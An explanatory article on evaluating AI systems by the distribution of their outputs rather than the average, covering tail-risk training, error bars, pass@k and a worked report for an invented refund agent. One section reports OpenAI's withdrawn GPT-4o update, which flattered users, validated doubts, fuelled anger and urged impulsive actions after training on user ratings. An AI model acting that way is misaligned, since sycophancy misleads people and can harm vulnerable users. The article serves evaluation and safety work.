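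In a toy experiment, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. DistilGPT2 added two tokens to "This man is a", and an output counted as bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary methods reduced the probability of bad outputs quickly and then almost stopped. Their new method, RePULSe, kept reducing it to a much lower level. All the methods had nearly the same average reward, so the average did not reveal this difference.

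Tests on models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters gave a similar but less clear result. At low rates of bad output, RePULSe offered a better balance between average reward and bad outputs, although it made only half as many updates to the main model. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack, but that test used only ten prompts. For the larger model, the researchers sampled 10,000 replies from each trained version. Even if a sample contained no bad replies, the true rate could be as high as 0.03%, so the test can't show whether the method works on one-in-a-million failures.

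The extra sampling is a disadvantage when the main model still has much to learn. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, RePULSe did much worse than ordinary methods that had made twice as many updates. A well-trained model may also produce too few bad replies for the second model to learn from. The second model is harmful by design, so a developer would have to guard it against theft.

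### How often does a safe average hide an unsafe tail?

The best available count of such cases comes from simulated control tasks, such as steering a robot to a target. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) trained 175 controllers, running each of seven methods five times on each of five tasks. In 18 of them (10%), the average cost was within budget but the CVaR was over it.

That rate depends heavily on the set-up, because the researchers added occasional cost spikes to create this kind of risk. Some of the 175 controllers exceeded the average budget, so the rate among those that met it must be higher than 10%. The test could also miss rare spikes, because each controller's CVaR was the highest cost in its 20 test episodes. A spike that occurs in 1% of episodes would appear in only 18% of such tests.

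In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), Tetteh and Fleming tested nine combinations of five standard methods and three navigation tasks, with a cost budget of 25. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But in eight of the nine combinations, the average across all episodes was also over budget, so checking that average would have revealed the problem. The exception had an average cost of 19 and a worst-10% average of 139, and it also performed the task poorly.

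None of the language-model studies above reports how many trained models met an average cap but failed a tail test. The nearest figure is for replies rather than models: one-third of samples were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, which is too many to call a tail. Counting the models that fail would require training many under the same cap and sampling enough replies from each to measure the tail.

### What training on the tail costs

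Tail training uses fewer examples. If a program samples 512 replies and uses only the worst 1%, it learns from about five, and the direction of each update depends heavily on which five they are. Zhao and colleagues identify this waste of samples as a central problem with CVaR methods.

Tail training can also lower average reward, but how much depends on the task. On Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks with many hazards, stronger penalties reduced performance almost to zero, yet the worst-10% cost stayed above about 130. On the two simulated running tasks with the worst tails, several methods, including training with a lower cap on average cost, brought the tail within budget without ruining performance. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a controller can often be safe and successful in the same episode. For a chatbot, this would mean that tail training lowers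 average reward only slightly where a safe reply can also be helpful.

Errors in human labels become more damaging. CVaR can give a case in the tail up to 1/α times its normal weight, so at α = 0.01 a mistake about one of the worst cases can count 100 times as much. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that receives K comparisons, of which an attacker has reversed up to C. They prove that its total shortfall from the best possible policy grows no faster than about

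(d/κ) × √(K/α) + (d/κ) × C/α

where d is the number of features that determine the reward and κ describes how clearly the comparisons reflect it. Moving from the ordinary average (α = 1) to the worst 1% multiplies the first term by 10 and the second, which comes from the reversed labels, by 100. This is an upper limit for their own method under simplified assumptions, so the actual damage may be smaller. Their method gives less weight to comparisons in areas where the reward estimate is still uncertain, and this reduced the shortfall in simulations of four kinds of attack.

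### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

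The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so training on their ratings can encourage agreement.

Before release, automated evaluations of the update generally looked fine in aggregate, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and chose to rely on the positive results from users.

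The main fault was that the ratings did not capture the problem. Flattering replies would tend to earn good ratings, so a CVaR of those ratings would have covered the replies that users disliked and missed the flattering ones. The ratings also recorded users' immediate reactions, and OpenAI later said that it should have given more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The behaviour also seems to have been common, since some testers noticed a change before release and OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days of completing the release. A tester who has 30 conversations has a 96% chance of seeing a fault that affects one conversation in ten, but only a 0.3% chance of seeing one that affects one in 10,000. If the release checks had included a sycophancy score, its average would probably have risen enough to show the problem.

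An average could still have hidden the most serious cases, because few users may have been affected. Flattering someone's poem does little harm, but encouraging someone to act on a delusion could do a great deal. OpenAI mentioned risks to mental health but published no figures on how often such replies occurred or how severe they were. Among other remedies, it planned to test for sycophancy before release and to be willing to block a launch over testers' concerns, even when the A/B results look good.

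## How should an evaluation report a distribution?

The right summary depends on the decision, so an evaluation has to start there. Suppose an online shop is considering an AI agent that handles refund requests. If staff will approve every refund, the shop mainly needs to know how often the agent gets a request right. If the agent will send the money itself, the shop also needs to know whether it fails on the same requests each time and how often it pays the wrong person. An evaluator could proceed in this order:

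1. Name the decision, and say which requests and which version of the agent it covers.
2. Choose the summary that the decision needs.
3. Run the agent with the decoding settings, tools and retries that it will have in use.
4. Choose how many prompts to test and how many samples to draw for each.
5. Estimate the summary and its uncertainty.
6. Report the distribution along with the summary.

Official guidance on the second step is brief. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, suggests reporting mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. It also asks evaluators to state how they combined repeated attempts at a prompt, because pass@k, a majority vote and an average measure different things.

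Some evaluators lower the temperature to get steadier scores. Miller (2024) advises against this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an early guide to the statistics of language model tests. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with one token, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance from sampling is 1/6. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This removes the sampling variance but raises the variance between questions to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, but sampling more answers per question can no longer reduce it.

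If the decision concerns the most a model can do, the evaluator may tune the prompts and settings for the best results, but then has to use separate test items for the final score. The Network suggests a starting split of 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 items, that leaves 40 to 60 for the final score, which roughly doubles its standard error compared with using all 200. The Network adds that the size of each set usually matters more than the percentages.

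### How many prompts, and how many samples for each?

Let xᵢ be the agent's true success rate on prompt i, and let B be the variance of these rates between prompts. The evaluator runs each prompt K times and records the average score, which is xᵢ plus a sampling error. If the error of a single run has an average variance of W, the error of an average of K independent runs has an average variance of W/K. The error is zero on average for every prompt, so it is uncorrelated with xᵢ, and the two variances add up to B + W/K. Averaging over N independently chosen prompts divides the total by N. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured mean and the true one, is therefore

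standard error = √( (B + W/K) / N )

Suppose the shop tests 200 requests, the mean success rate is 0.7, B is 0.12 and W is 0.09. (With pass-or-fail scores, B and W have to add up to 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21.)

| Prompts (N) | Runs per prompt (K) | Total runs | Standard error for similar new prompts | Standard error for these prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
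| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| 200 | Unlimited | – | 0.024 | 0 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.023 | 0.015 |

Increasing the number of runs tenfold reduces the error for new prompts only from 0.032 to 0.025. Testing 400 prompts once each gives a smaller error with a fifth as many runs.

The last column leaves out B because it concerns only the prompts in the test. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these two targets generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the guide, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The shop cares about future customers, so it needs the larger error. A developer checking whether an update changed the results on a fixed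 test can use the smaller one.

New prompts also cost money. If writing and checking a prompt costs as much as R runs, the value of K that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget is about

K = √( R × W / B )

When R is 20, K is about 4. If a prompt costs no more than a run, one run per prompt is best for estimating the mean.

Extra runs per prompt matter more when an evaluator compares two models on the same prompts. The same prompts tend to be hard for both models, so much of the between-prompt variance cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each prompt. Suppose a second agent has the same B and W as the first, and their success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts. The between-prompt variance of the difference is 0.048, compared with 0.24 if the rates were uncorrelated. The standard error of the difference is 0.034 with one run per prompt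 and 0.018 with ten.

Miller gives a similar example with 198 questions, where going from one sample per question to ten lowers the smallest gap the test has an 80% chance of detecting from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Those gaps should be 12.9 and 6.8 points, because two variances of 1/12 with a correlation of 0.5 give a paired variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 in the paper. The same error affects Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, which comes from an example where detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions instead of the correct 727.

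Repeated runs are also the only way to measure consistency, which an average can hide. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard reasoning tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models' results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same problem than their results on the arguments did, but varied more from one problem to another.

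Ten runs per prompt give only a rough estimate of the distribution. A prompt with a 90% success rate passes all ten runs 35% of the time, and a failure that occurs in 1% of runs has a 10% chance of appearing in the ten. An evaluator looking for rare failures therefore also needs the methods for estimating small harm probabilities.

### Error bars for groups of questions and small tests

The usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that the test questions are independent, but many tests ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations between questions in the same group:

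clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of questions, s̄ is the mean score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j from the same group. If the scores within each group are uncorrelated, the sum is close to zero. If all the scores in a group are identical, the group counts as a single question. For Anthropic models, accounting for the groups raised the standard error on the reading test DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points, because its 9,622 questions came from only 588 groups. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only from 0.46 to 0.51.

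Repeated runs of one prompt form a group too. If the shop's evaluator treated 2,000 runs on 200 prompts as 2,000 independent tests, the calculated standard error would be 0.010 instead of 0.025. The simplest way to avoid this is to average the runs for each prompt first, then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates clustered and paired intervals from ordinary evaluation results.

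These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, accept using the theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions but argue against it for those with fewer than a few hundred, where the error bars are usually much too narrow. For example, if a model answers all 20 questions on a benchmark correctly, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%.

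Bowyer and colleagues recommend several replacements, some of them Bayesian. A Bayesian method starts with a prior, an assumption about how plausible each success rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible, 20 correct answers out of 20 give a 95% interval from 84% to 99.9%. With 140 correct answers out of 200, the Bayesian interval and the usual one differ by less than a percentage point. The objection therefore matters most for very small tests and for scores close to 0% or 100%, which are common in safety testing.

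### A Bayesian estimate for repeated runs

Hariri and colleagues, who want to replace pass@k, give each question its own uniform prior. After c successes in K runs, the estimate for that question is

(c + 1) / (K + 2)

They average these estimates over the questions. The method can also handle partial marks and separate categories such as refusals or badly formatted answers.

The average of these estimates always equals (K × average accuracy + 1) / (K + 2), so the method ranks models exactly as average accuracy does. The Bayesian calculation also gives an interval for each score. In a simulation with 30 questions, two imaginary models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. The method ranked them correctly 84% of the time after 80 runs of every question, and 95% of the time after about 199 runs. An evaluator who checked the intervals after 80 runs would see that it was too early to name a winner.

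But separate uniform priors can distort the score itself. In the shop's test, ten runs per prompt gave an average of 70%. The Bayesian estimate is 8/12, or 66.7%, with a 95% interval from 65.3% to 68.1%, which excludes the measured average. Two hundred independent uniform priors amount to near-certainty, before any testing, that the overall average lies between 46% and 54%. Hariri and colleagues also show how to convert the result back to ordinary average accuracy, which gives 70% plus or minus 1.7 points, and readers should see that version. It still covers only the 200 prompts in the test, so it leaves out the variation that future requests would add.

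Results from an earlier version of a model can also serve as the prior. In simulations, this improved rankings when there were few runs of the new version, but a prior based on too many old runs made later rankings worse.

The NIST guide's preferred approach avoids the problem with separate priors by fitting one statistical model to all the results. It estimates from the data how much the questions differ in difficulty and how much each language model's results vary on the same question. This gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but it depends on more assumptions than a plain average does.

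### Is pass@k noisy or stable?

Researchers who track models during training have made the opposite recommendation to Hariri and colleagues. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, propose pass@16 as a steadier measure than the score of a single answer. They tested whether scores rose consistently as training went on, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if every later version scores higher. Averaged over four maths and programming tests, switching to pass@16 raised the correlation by about 0.07 for each of three models. (For the smallest model, the paper prints an average of 0.562, but the four results it lists average 0.71.)

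This compares many samples with one answer, so it doesn't show that pass@16 is steadier than the average of the same samples. The paper's own formula for the variance helps to settle the matter. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the sampling error of pass@k is about

k × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

times the error of average accuracy from the same runs. With k = 16 and p = 0.1, pass@16 has 3.3 times the error. Above p = 0.17 it has less, and at p = 0.5 it has almost none, because nearly every group of 16 attempts includes a success. Pass@16 is then stable for the same reason that it can't distinguish a model that solves the problem half of the time from one that always solves it. Neither measure is always the steadier, so noise alone is a poor reason for choosing between them.

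### When more prompts don't help

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its replies into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks to find out how far their rankings would hold up under other conditions. They use a reliability score from 0 to 1, which is the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Leaving out some smaller terms, the reliability of a ranking of models is

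M / ( M + T / number of tasks + S / number of scaffolds )

where M is the variance between models, T is the variance from some models doing better on particular tasks, and S is the variance from some models doing better with particular scaffolds. If M and S are equal and the test uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, however many tasks there are.

Rankings of complete agents, each a model with a fixed scaffold, had reliabilities from 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves had reliabilities from 0.15 to 0.84, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised these by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Most of the benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates of S are uncertain.

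The shop will use one scaffold, so it can test the model with only that scaffold. A laboratory that wants to claim its model is better than a rival's needs to test with several.

### Official guidance on repeated runs and worst cases

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a broader draft guide to automated tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement because consistency is worth measuring for its own sake. It also asks for reports to include the worst outcomes and the distribution of failure severity, and says the draft already lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice.

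The Princeton researchers run each task five times, which is enough to reveal large inconsistencies. However, a model with a 90% success rate on a task will still pass all five runs 59% of the time.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends several runs per item, without giving a number. Its document leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a given way, and the interpretation of results, and it applies only partly to agents. The guidance on worst-case statistics therefore does not cover the tests where rare failures matter most.

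### What to include

A report on a model or agent should contain:

- The exact version, the decoding settings, the reasoning effort, the tools, the safeguards and the number of retries. Pan and colleagues point out that evidence about one configuration may no longer hold once any of these change.
- The number of prompts, where they came from, whether they fall into groups, and the number of runs for each.
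- Pass@1 with an interval, and whether the interval covers only these prompts or similar new ones too.
- A histogram of success rates per prompt, with the median and a low quantile.
- Pass@k and pass^k for several values of k, up to the number of runs per prompt.
- The number of failures at each level of severity, and how many prompts they came from.
- An upper bound for any serious failure that didn't occur.
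- The judge's rates of false alarms and of missed failures. Reading only the flagged outputs can't reveal the misses, so people also need to check unflagged outputs or plant known failures.

Repeated runs of one prompt don't count as independent tests of new prompts for the upper bound. If 2,000 runs on 200 prompts contain no severe failure, the 3/n rule gives a bound of 0.15% on the average rate for those 200 prompts, but the safe bound for new prompts is 3/200, or 1.5%.

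A report on a reward model also needs to give the spread of people's ratings of the same reply. It needs to give the true reward at the value of n that the product will use, as judged by people or another source that played no part in training the reward model.

An evaluator can estimate the true reward for many values of n from one set of outputs. Suppose people have rated m outputs to a prompt, and the evaluator ranks them by proxy reward from 1 (lowest) to m (highest). The chance that best-of-n would choose the output with rank i is

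C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n)

which is the share of all groups of n in which that output has the highest proxy reward. With 16 rated outputs and n = 4, the top output has a weight of 25% and the next one 20%. Multiplying each output's human rating by its weight and adding up the results gives the expected true reward.

### A filled-in report

Here is what the shop's evaluator might write about Heron, an invented refund agent.

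| | Heron 1.2 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Can Heron send refunds without staff approval? The shop expects 1,000 requests a day |
| Set-up | Temperature 0.8, no top-p limit, no retries, the shop's own scaffold and tools; a reward model picks the best of four draft messages to the customer |
| Test | 200 requests drawn at random from last month's, one per customer; ten runs each |
| Pass@1 | 70%; 95% interval 65% to 75% for similar new requests |
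| Success rate per request | Median 90%; a quarter of requests at 40% or lower; a tenth at 0% |
| Minor violations (skipped a required check) | 14 runs in 2,000, from nine requests |
| Moderate violations (wrong amount, under $50) | 4 runs in 2,000, all from one request |
| Severe violations (money sent to the wrong person) | None; 95% upper bound 0.17% for these requests and 1.7% for new ones, allowing for the judge's misses |
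| Grading | A program checked whether each request succeeded, and a language model looked for violations. Staff confirmed 18 of its 31 flags. It missed 10 of 100 planted violations |
| Customer messages, average staff rating out of 5 | 3.8 for a single draft, 4.1 for the best of four, 3.9 for the best of 16 |
| Disagreement between raters | Average standard deviation of 0.8 points for the same message |
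| Not tested | Customers who try to deceive the agent; requests in other languages |
| Recommendation | Staff should keep approving every refund |

Number of requests by successes in ten runs:

| Successes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 15 | 24 | 82 |

Results over repeated attempts:

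| k | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success (pass@k) | 70% | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| All successes (pass^k) | 70% | 61% | 49% | 41% |

Few of the requests have a success rate near the 70% average. Heron handled 82 of them correctly every time and failed on 20 every time. If staff can work out what those 20 have in common and handle such requests themselves, Heron's pass@1 on the rest would be about 78%. That figure is biased slightly upward, because it comes from the same runs that identified the 20.

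The recommendation depends on how common severe violations could be, even though none occurred in the test. At 1,000 requests a day, an upper bound of 1.7% is consistent with as many as 17 payments a day to the wrong person. More runs of the same 200 requests wouldn't lower this bound. Staff could instead keep approving refunds and record what Heron would have done. The shop would have 3,000 new requests in three days, and if none led to a severe violation, the bound would fall to about 0.1%. That could still mean one payment a day to the wrong person, so the shop has to decide in advance how low the bound must be.

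The reward model helps at the setting the shop plans to use, but raising the number of drafts from four to 16 would lower the staff ratings.

A report with room for only two numbers should give pass@1 with its interval and the count of severe failures with its upper bound. A third number should be pass^k, with k set to the number of consecutive successes the job requires. An evaluator who can't run each prompt ten times can still estimate pass^2 from two runs of each. For Heron, the short report would give a 70% success rate (65% to 75%), no severe violations in 200 requests run ten times each (upper bound of 1.7% for new requests), and a 49% chance of handling the same request correctly five times in a row.
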